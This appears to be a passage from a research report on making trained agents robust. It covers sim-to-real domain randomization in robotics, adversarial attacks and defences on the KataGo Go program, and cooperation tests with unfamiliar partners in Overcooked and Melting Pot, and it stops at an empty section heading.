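"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" describes tests in which researchers disturbed the real hand in ways they had not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but the researchers did not count successes and failures, so these tests show only that the policy could sometimes cope.

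### Learning about the conditions during a trial

Chen and colleagues' theory of domain randomization relies on a policy that uses its history to infer which environment it is in. Akkaya and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took the longest, roughly 1.6 seconds more than later flips, which averaged about 4 seconds. Failures were also most common in the first few flips.

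The researchers then erased the policy's memory partway through a series of flips. The next flip took longer, and the time came down again over the following flips. When they left the memory intact but suddenly changed the physics, flips slowed in the same way and failures became more common. The policy was apparently still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.

In another experiment, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. They had not explicitly trained the policy to store size or mass. The network's predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial but soon became more than 80% accurate. Accuracy for the Rubik's cube's mass reached only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

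This is good evidence that training on varied environments can teach an agent to investigate and adjust, at least in simulation. But adjusting takes time, and the hand can't recover once it drops the cube. On the real robot, drops also seemed more common early in a trial. An agent in a crisis may likewise be unable to recover from an early mistake.

### When the simulator is wrong in ways that ranges don't cover

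In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that adding random pushes to training was not enough to make controllers work well on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They trained 100 controllers to trot in a standard simulator, 100 in the same simulator with random pushes, and 100 in an improved simulator with random pushes. They then ran the best three from each group on the robot, three times each. All nine did well in simulation, but only the three from the improved simulator did well on the robot.

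The standard simulator had two serious errors. Its motors stayed stable under settings that make real motors oscillate, and it left out the delay between a command and the sensor reading that showed its effect. On the real Minitaur robot, that delay was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure its pieces, wrote a new motor model and added the delay to the simulator. Controllers failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the new motor model or the delay.

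Random pushes could not make up for these errors. Tan and colleagues found that pushes and randomized physical properties had similar effects, so varying mass and friction would probably not have been enough either. The Minitaur results suggest that extra forces can stand in for moderate simulator errors, as Pinto and colleagues proposed, but not for errors in how the simulator models the machine's response to commands.

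Randomization helped once the simulator was accurate. The best controllers combined it with a small set of sensor readings, and trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. They moved more cautiously, which lowered their average scores in simulation. *Learning-based legged locomotion*, a 2024 review, also identifies motor behaviour as a dominant source of modelling error for walking robots in general. It describes later simulators in which a neural network imitates the real motors, and one whose model of soft ground improved walking on similar terrain.

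Randomization isn't always needed. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a larger four-legged robot called Laikago without it. The real robot walked, carried 8 to 10 kg of extra weight and climbed slopes of 4 degrees. An earlier team had failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to making the motors respond less stiffly and giving the policy an estimate of the body's speed. They conclude that randomization may be unnecessary with such design choices and may make the robot too cautious, but that it may not be sufficient without them.

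The simulated tests still overestimated the real robot's performance in some cases. With a pacing gait, the simulated robot could carry about 20 kg of extra weight, but the real one could carry only 8 kg.

In *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning*, Jia, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot on simulated flat ground, with standard ranges for speed and payload. The robot collapsed immediately on real sand and gravel. A second policy, also trained only on flat ground, included a module that uses simplified physical equations and live sensor readings to estimate and correct errors in the robot's movements. With this policy, the robot crossed sand, gravel, lawn and flagstones. Randomizing the terrain might also have helped, but the module worked without anyone listing the terrains in advance.

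### Which properties are worth varying

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 real trials to find out which kinds of variation help. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model learned five tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls and ringing a bell, by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations of each. In the real tests, Jin and colleagues changed the tablecloth, the lighting, the objects and their positions, and the clutter. These are the success rates averaged over the five tasks:

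| What varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the camera's position or the table's height helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that this teaches the model to connect what it sees with where it has to move. Changing the background or camera position at every moment of an episode, rather than once at the start, raised average success by about 6 more percentage points.

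Even with all five properties varied, the robot hit a block with a hammer in only 11.5% of real trials, compared with 49% of simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions. Varying roughly the same properties helped in both settings, but the simulated tests overestimated how well the robot would do.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, helped about as much as randomization. In a separate experiment with a slightly modified model, imitation alone gave an average real-world success rate of 5.6%. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%. Imitation alone probably did poorly because a model that only copies good demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

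The most important properties to vary differed between these experiments. Irrelevant objects were essential for Tobin and colleagues' vision system but made almost no difference to Jin and colleagues' robot. Varying table height, which Tobin and colleagues had kept fixed, helped Jin and colleagues' robot the most. For Peng and colleagues' arm, timing and sensor noise mattered more than mass. The rankings also depend on how widely the researchers varied each property, and a range of table heights can't be compared with a range of wallpapers on a common scale.

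He and Xu reviewed 232 works on transfer in robot learning up to November 2026 and conclude that randomization makes policies more robust but risks making them too cautious. Correcting the simulator removes errors that developers can identify, and policies that adapt during use can handle some of the remaining errors. Many systems combine all three methods, and He and Xu say that separating their contributions requires experiments that change one at a time.

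He and Xu also graded one claim from each of 185 papers on all kinds of transfer. In 145 cases, the comparison isolated the effect of whatever the robot had reused, but only 15 papers also reported how much results varied. They found no independent replications. Experiments on many different machines support the broad finding that randomization can help real robots, but the exact percentages from any one experiment are less reliable.

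Robot developers can find their mistakes by testing on a real robot. Tan and colleagues learned that their motor model was wrong when the real Minitaur sank to the ground under a controller that had worked in simulation. Developers of a crisis simulator would have almost no comparable trials. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, warn that simulated data often lack the rare events found in real data, and that added noise seldom captures the full complexity of real conditions. Without real trials, developers may not discover which events they left out.

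### Physical surprises and opponents

Most of the surprises in these trials were new values of known quantities, such as friction, weight or delay. A policy trained on broad ranges of these quantities can handle many such differences without anyone measuring them. It can sometimes also handle changes that the simulator did not include, probably because they affect the machine in similar ways to the changes it did include. A glove, for example, alters the fingers' grip much as a change in friction would.

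Losing the use of a finger is closer to a change of rules, because it takes moves away from the agent. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in simulation by disabling a random joint after ten flips. Failures rose sharply, then gradually declined as the policy adjusted, but the policy never did quite as well as when the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that its memory may have settled on the earlier conditions. In a crisis, an agent used to a cooperative government might likewise be slow to adjust if that government stopped cooperating.

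None of these trials tested the robot against a new strategy, because none included an opponent trying to make it fail. Physical conditions also aren't disguised to mislead an agent that is learning about them. A heavy cube feels heavy from the first flip, whereas a government preparing to attack may act peacefully until it is ready. An agent that has learned to infer its conditions from experience could conclude that the government is peaceful, as that government intends. Success rates on hardware are therefore weak evidence of how a policy will perform against opponents.

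## Deliberate attacks on hardened agents in Go

To test how a trained agent copes with an opponent looking for its weaknesses, researchers freeze the agent and train a second one, the attacker, solely to beat it. The attacker must make legal moves like any other player. Because the frozen agent no longer learns, researchers can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a way to beat it. The agent is at least as exploitable as the attacker's results show.

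The exploiters in AlphaStar's league also look for weaknesses, but the main agents keep learning and can correct them, which a frozen agent can't do. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on frozen agents as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a system and then leave it unchanged.

A fair test of an agent already defended against known attacks needs an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against the defended agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The most successful 5% of attackers were mostly different for each defence. An agent that withstands an attack that defeated another agent may therefore still lose to an attacker trained against it.

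### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while a blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained to attack the runner stopped it in 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

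To see why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the attacker 99% of the time but lost more often to the normal blocker. The attacker had been winning because seeing it disrupted the runner's play, not because it physically blocked the runner.

Most of the agents could handle an opponent whose behaviour was merely unusual. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in the blocking and sumo contests, though they won up to 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout.

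Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the old one had, by tripping the runner up. A runner retrained only against the attacker also lost its ability to beat the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

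These robots were not very skilled, so better agents might not have the same weaknesses. Go is a good test of this because programs have played it far better than any human for years.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

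KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and more search steps let it examine more of them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. Their attacker began as an untrained network and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest with increasing amounts of search. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

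The first successful attack was a trick with the end of the game. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker led KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found what they call the cyclic attack:

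1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones gradually join up into a large ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to it.
3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which is easy, but it plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring and takes a decisive lead.

The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million steps per move, which take over an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

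The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Such a cycle is surprising around a player as strong as KataGo, given Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture of games.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

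### Training on the attack

Such a weakness should be easier to fix in Go than in most settings. KataGo is far better than any human, its opponents have few legal moves, and a novice can learn to beat the cyclic attack after a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the simplest defence in December 2022. He started some of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker every time, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, it won 92% of games. This extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker had to change its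 old strategy only slightly.

They also trained an attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to steer it toward a different one. It found the "gift" attack, which uses Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, after which KataGo needs to capture one stone in return. That capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives, and KataGo's position collapses.

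The cyclic attack works because KataGo misjudges whether a ring-shaped group is safe. In the gift attack, KataGo fails to account for a rule it has always played under, even though one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would have been a poor move even without the rule. Practice with rings was very unlikely to fix this failure, and the gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps per move.

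Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. In the full version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that by May the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the win rate of one of the refined cyclic attacks had dropped from 65% to 3%. They then refined an older cyclic attacker against the May network for 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training. The resulting attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 search steps and 56% at 65,536.

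### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to train an agent until attackers could find no new ways to beat it. They started with the undefended network of 2022, trained it against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved agent, and repeated this nine times. In each round, the agent played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would stay good at ordinary Go.

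The agent quickly learned to beat each attacker, and the final agent beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained after the agent's last round of practice, won 59% of games at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536. Another attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate agents, won 81% at 512 steps. It trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended agent.

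Every attacker in the nine rounds used some form of the cyclic attack. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The agent apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of ring without learning that rings in general can be captured, so even many examples prepared it poorly for similar ones.

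The final agent also became weaker at ordinary play. With 4,096 search steps for each side, it lost 66% of games to the undefended network it had started from.

### A different kind of network

Other Go programs lost to the cyclic attack too. Many of them use a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program won two of three games against professionals.

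The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 search steps. The share is small, but an amateur would beat the same attacker easily. After refinement, the attacker won 78% of games, although the program used 65,536 search steps per move. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an agent plays only against itself. Both players may misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to attack one.

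The table shows how often the attackers won. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the agent. The attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Agent | Attack | Agent's search steps | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
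| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Refined cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Refined cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Refined cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
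| Nine rounds | Separate cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separate cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Refined cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer program briefly, and most of the computing power used on the attacker went into its earlier training against KataGo. Refining the attacker took less computing power than training the transformer program.

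### How much the defences helped

The defences did make attacks harder. At 65,536 search steps, the December 2023 network lost 27% of games to an attacker refined against it, while the undefended network lost 72% to the original attacker even with 10 million steps. The separate attack on the nine-round agent nearly stopped working at 4,096 steps. A third attacker, which starts by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 steps but only 5% at 4,096. More search didn't stop the strongest attackers, but an attack trained with little compute may fail against an agent that has time to search further ahead.

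Training the agent to defend against known attacks also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find attacks using less computing power. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the original attack, describes two possibilities: KataGo might have one or two bugs that further training could remove, or a new attacker might always be able to find another exploit. The later results fall between these. Most of the attacks exploit the same underlying weakness, but training on many examples has not removed it, and the gift attack revealed another.

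The conditions favored the attackers, who could play the frozen agent as often as they liked and query its network to see how it would play in any position. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender who kept updating the agent while an attacker was still learning might do better.

The nine-round defence also exposed the agent to a much narrower range of opponents than a league would, because each attacker started from the previous one. Some attackers were weak, much like the undertrained exploiters in Han and colleagues' StarCraft league. Those from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the agent once it used 16 or more search steps. Both groups of Go researchers suggest that league training or policy-space response oracles might find the cyclic attack during training and remove it, but neither group tested this.

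The closest test, in *FightLadder* (2024), used a fighting video game. Its league had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. Researchers froze the trained agents and trained new exploiters against them. Ding reports that these exploiters won less often against agents trained in the league or with policy-space response oracles than against the agent from which both methods had started. A fuller population therefore helped, but human players could still beat the agents fairly consistently with simple plans, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

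### Later work on Go

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games by the original cyclic attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% for this network and 70% for a purely convolutional one. Both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play. Because the attacker had no chance to adapt, this is a weaker test of robustness than those by Tseng and colleagues, in which agents that beat old attackers lost to new ones.

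KataGo's developers released a larger and stronger kind of network in May 2024, and they have since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games, reports that the transformer version misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test that trains new attackers against it. It may resist the known attacks, but greater strength in ordinary play did not protect earlier versions.

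### From Go to a crisis

Go's rules never change and both players see the whole board, so the only unfamiliar thing an attacker can bring is a new strategy, which training against varied opponents is meant to prepare an agent for. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make an agent robust in such a well-defined game, they will find it even harder in open-ended settings. A crisis adds hidden information and moves that the simulator may lack, so their argument is convincing when the agent faces an opponent who can prepare as thoroughly as these attackers did.

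In many crises, no opponent can train extensively against the agent. The original cyclic attacker needed over 2,200 GPU-days of training against copies of KataGo. A government may meet a rival's agent only a few times and have no copy to practise against. The government's behaviour might be unfamiliar to the agent, but it would not have been selected to make the agent fail. The limp robots rarely won outside the penalty shootout, and the simple hand-written strategies that Wang and colleagues tried did not work well against KataGo once it could no longer pass too early. KataGo's years of public use also suggest that its worst weaknesses seldom came up by accident.

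An agent can fail far more often against a trained attacker than against ordinary opponents. If an ordinary opponent triggers a weakness by chance in one encounter out of 10,000, the chance of this happening in 20 encounters is about 0.2%. An opponent who knows the weakness and can exploit it 97% of the time will probably succeed in the first encounter. Failure against a trained attacker therefore shows that a weakness exists, but is little evidence of how often it would matter when nobody is looking for it.

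An opponent might still learn of a weakness without access to the agent. Wang and colleagues' cyclic attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players did much better once they understood the attack. A government could study a public model that resembles its rival's agent, find a trick and pass it on to its diplomats or commanders. The government would also need a motive, and it would have more reason to use a trick that makes the agent back down than one that starts a war.

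KataGo rarely fails by accident, but it had practised the exact game it later played, over a huge number of games. An agent for a naval blockade would have practised only in a rough imitation of one, so even ordinary behaviour by another government might lead it into situations that it judges badly.

If that happened, the agent might not detect it in time to break off or ask a person to take over. KataGo could not have done so reliably, because it predicted an almost certain win until just before it lost. A human amateur watching the game could have seen the danger and saved the ring. People overseeing an agent in a crisis could sometimes do the same, if they had time to step in and did not defer to the agent because of its record.

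*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes a related experiment that, unlike the Go attacks, changed the rules. In small card games and a few other games, an adversary learned which legal moves to take away from agents trained by self-play. In a version of poker with 50 possible states, this did 2.2 times as much damage as removing moves at random, and in one with 5,531 states it did 4.8 times as much. The agents did not recover with further training. A change of rules can therefore be much more harmful when an opponent chooses it than when it is random. For example, a rival that closes the one shipping route an agent relies on may do far more damage than a storm that closes a route at random.

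## Held-out tests with new partners, tasks and rules

KataGo's attackers shared no interest with it, but most crises are mixed-motive, so the parties may also need to coordinate. For example, two warships meeting in a narrow strait can pass safely if both turn left or both turn right. Zero-sum games such as Go don't require this kind of coordination, so an agent could win at all of them and still fail to coordinate with a stranger. Researchers test for this by pairing a trained agent with partners it has never encountered. Other held-out tests give the agent new tasks or change the rules during play.

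### Habits that strangers do not share

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs in a small kitchen carry ingredients to a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward, and in most kitchens either chef can do any job.

In a zero-sum game, self-play tends to expose an agent's weaknesses because a copy of the agent gains by exploiting them. When the reward is shared, exposing a partner's weakness lowers the reward for both players, so the copies learn to avoid exposing it. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) report a self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself in a cramped kitchen. It had learned to expect the two chefs to always move around each other clockwise. With a competent partner that moved counterclockwise, each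 chef waited for the other to get out of the way, and the team scored 4.6.

People also have habits that an agent may not share. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with a network that imitated human players, even though no player was trying to make them fail.

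### Fictitious co-play

A simple remedy is to practise with many partners who learned separately. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version fictitious co-play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting network. Save a copy of each at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
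2. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from them.

Separate training runs can settle on different habits, and early copies of the agents stand in for partners who are still learning. These partners don't change while the new agent trains, so it has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by removing the early copies, and then by giving the finished partners different network designs instead. The table shows average deliveries per episode with partners kept out of training:

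| Held-out partner | All copies | Finished copies only | Finished copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Variety in skill helped most. The result in the bottom row is the least surprising, since the full population already contained untrained partners. But including early copies also more than doubled the score with the network that imitates people.

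In a study with 114 human participants, teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other agent tested, including one trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. Participants often stood still, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do, and some of the other agents got stuck until the person moved. This is good evidence that training with artificial partners can prepare agents to work with people, at least in a simple game where everyone has the same goal.

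Training with varied partners may not carry over to people who want something slightly different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every partner trained on the game's reward cooks it. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent then spoils that person's tomato soup because no partner in training had that plan. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) explain in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* that the remedy was to give training partners hidden preferences drawn at random. An agent for a crisis would likewise need practice with governments whose aims look inefficient to its designers, such as one that will accept heavy losses to avoid public humiliation.

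### Varied populations with a single habit

Training agents from different random networks does not guarantee that they will behave differently. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game where two players must meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four self-play agents each. On average, the agents in a population favoured only 2.8 different landmarks, and in one population all four favoured the same one.

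Chance can explain this result. Four agents that each picked a landmark at random would cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7 landmarks on average. Thirty-two agents, the number in Strouse and colleagues' population, would cover almost exactly 4, so a larger population would probably solve the problem.

The collapse in Overcooked was more serious. All 20 self-play agents spent most of their effort fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and almost none serving soup. Additional self-play agents would probably have had the same habit. Agents that trained with these partners never learned to load onions, because their partners always did it. When they met a partner that only served soup, the team scored nothing. Adding earlier copies of the same partners did not help, because the copies had the same habit, only with less skill.

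Some methods reward partners for being different. Maximum entropy population-based training uses the entropy of the population's average policy, which measures how hard it is to predict an action without knowing which partner took it. If the partners' policies are π₁ to π_K and their average is π̄, this entropy has two parts:

H(π̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(πₖ) + JSD(π₁, …, π_K).

The first part of the reward measures how random each partner is, and the second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the partners differ from each other. If one of two partners always goes left and the other always goes right, the reward is 1 bit, all from the second part. If both choose by tossing a coin, the reward is also 1 bit, all from the first part. Two partners with different habits can therefore earn the same reward as two that act at random. Even real differences in movement may not matter, since two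 chefs can take different routes and both carry only onions.

PopGen describes differences in words instead. A language model writes short descriptions of ways to play, keeps the best ones and turns each into a program. A second model watches the program play and judges whether it fits its description, and the program is rewritten if it doesn't. Teiletche and colleagues then trained agents with populations from each method and tested them with four scripted partners, each of which did only part of the work. These are the average team rewards in Overcooked over five runs:

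| Training partners | With training partners | With held-out partners | With the worst held-out partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 134 | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 157 | 41 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 126 | 34 | 2 |
| Partners trained to be incompatible (CoMeDi) | 313 | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 212 | 121 | 31 |

The comparison puts fictitious co-play at some disadvantage because it used copies from only four self-play runs here rather than 32. PopGen's worst-partner score also varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 45), so some of its agents must have done very badly with at least one partner.

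In a separate experiment, Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct partners from one to eight while keeping the amount of training fixed. With one or two, every agent scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose sharply, to as much as 39. Adding the fourth partner raised the average score by 34%, but further partners added little. Overcooked has only a few jobs to divide, so three or four partners can cover most of them. A crisis has far more possible roles and plans, so it could require many more partners. The held-out partners were all programs, so these results do not show how well PopGen's agents would work with people.

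Training with varied teammates does not always help agents work with new ones. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, used a game in which two observers spot moving targets for two drones to catch. In one group of agents, each player's policy rotated among three learning algorithms from episode to episode, while agents in the other group learned alongside the same teammates throughout. When joined by an unfamiliar teammate trained with a fourth algorithm, the rotated agents scored 175 on average and the fixed-teammate agents 129. With standard deviations of 180 and 154, the difference was not statistically significant, even though rotation had used three times as much training in total.

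Scores this scattered could hide a sizeable benefit from rotation, so this result does not show that it was useless. The simple agents' scores are more informative. They averaged 125 with their usual teammates and 129 with the new one, so they had apparently not formed habits that worked only with familiar teammates, and training with varied partners had little to correct. The value of such training depends on how many incompatible ways of cooperating a situation allows. The landmark game allows four, but this one may have allowed hardly any.

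### Partners that sabotage instead of differing

The incompatible partners in the table come from a more direct approach. Let J(π, π′) be the team's score when policies π and π′ play together. Each new partner π is trained to maximize

J(π, π) − λ · max J(π, πⱼ),

where the maximum is over the existing partners πⱼ and λ is a positive number. The new partner should do well with a copy of itself but badly with everyone else. A partner that meets at a different landmark satisfies this, which is what the method's designers want.

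A partner trained to score well with copies of itself and badly with other agents can do so by sabotaging the game whenever its teammate does not behave like a copy. An agent cannot learn to work with such a partner, because once the partner identifies it as a stranger, nothing it does will help. Similarly, an adversary that designs mazes can make them impossible to solve by walling off the goal.

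CoMeDi tries to prevent sabotage by starting some episodes with a stranger and then replacing the stranger with a copy of the new partner. The new partner scores only for what happens after the switch, so ruining the game beforehand lowers its own score. Agents trained this way can work well with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), players averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher only with the CoMeDi agent. People in the study followed several conventions, so an agent that knew only one would often have misread them.

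Lauffer and colleagues found that sabotage could persist despite this remedy. In the cramped kitchen, CoMeDi's partners scored 220 when paired with copies of themselves but 2 when paired with each other. They were blocking the plate dispenser so that unfamiliar partners could not finish a dish, although they seemed to have learned incompatible ways to cook.

Their own solution is to require that an adversary be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. Two ships meeting in a strait can illustrate this. The agent's ship turns left or right, and the other ship turns left, turns right or blocks the channel:

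| | Other turns left | Other turns right | Other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent turns right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both ships receive the score shown. An ordinary adversary always blocks, so both of the agent's choices score −1 and it learns nothing. Blocking is never a best response, so the new requirement rules it out. The adversary can still turn right against an agent that always turns left, because turning right is the best response to an agent that turns right. This gives the agent a reason to be less predictable. In equilibrium, the agent turns each way half the time and averages 0.5 against any rational partner. An agent that could watch the other ship first would do better.

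The requirement is hard to impose directly, so rational policy gradient gives each adversary a practice partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator is trained to play in ways that teach the adversary habits that will cause trouble for the agent, which involves calculating how its play will change the adversary's next learning steps. The manipulators are needed only during training.

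This method produced the counterclockwise chef that cut the self-play agent's score to 4.6. When Lauffer and colleagues used it to create varied partners in the same kitchen, the partners scored 240 with themselves and with each other, so there were almost no truly incompatible ways to cook in that kitchen. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against a rational attacker that maximized the agent's regret. An agent trained with a regret-based version of the method scored 0.84 against the same kind of attacker.

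Requiring adversaries to act rationally makes them more like real governments. But a government can act against its own interests by mistake or because its leaders disagree, and an agent trained only with rational partners would get no practice at responding to this. The method also relies on the payoffs written into the game, so designers who misjudge what a rival wants may rule out behaviour that the rival considers sensible.

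### Mixed motives and unfamiliar company

Overcooked does not include the conflict found in a crisis. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests that does. Many of the games are mixed-motive. In some, players share a resource that grows back slowly. Others are versions of Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma in which players walk around and collect items that determine their choices.

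Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. In the test, some of the players come from a background population that the agents have never met, and the score is the average reward of the developers' agents. Researchers trained most of the background players by reinforcement learning, with rewards chosen to produce particular behaviours. The developers' agents can be in the majority or the minority. In Chicken, for example, they may be a minority among players who always back down, a majority joined by aggressive players, or matched with players who cooperate until someone takes advantage of them.

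Melting Pot has more than 80 test scenarios, which revealed weaknesses in standard learning methods that did not show in training scores. A group of agents can score highly because every member cooperates, but have no defence against a newcomer that doesn't. Another group may be so used to conflict that it attacks a peaceful stranger. Melting Pot is closer to a crisis than Overcooked because the agent must work out whether cooperation is safe as well as how to cooperate. However, the map, moves and payoffs are the same in training and testing.

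### New games for the same agent

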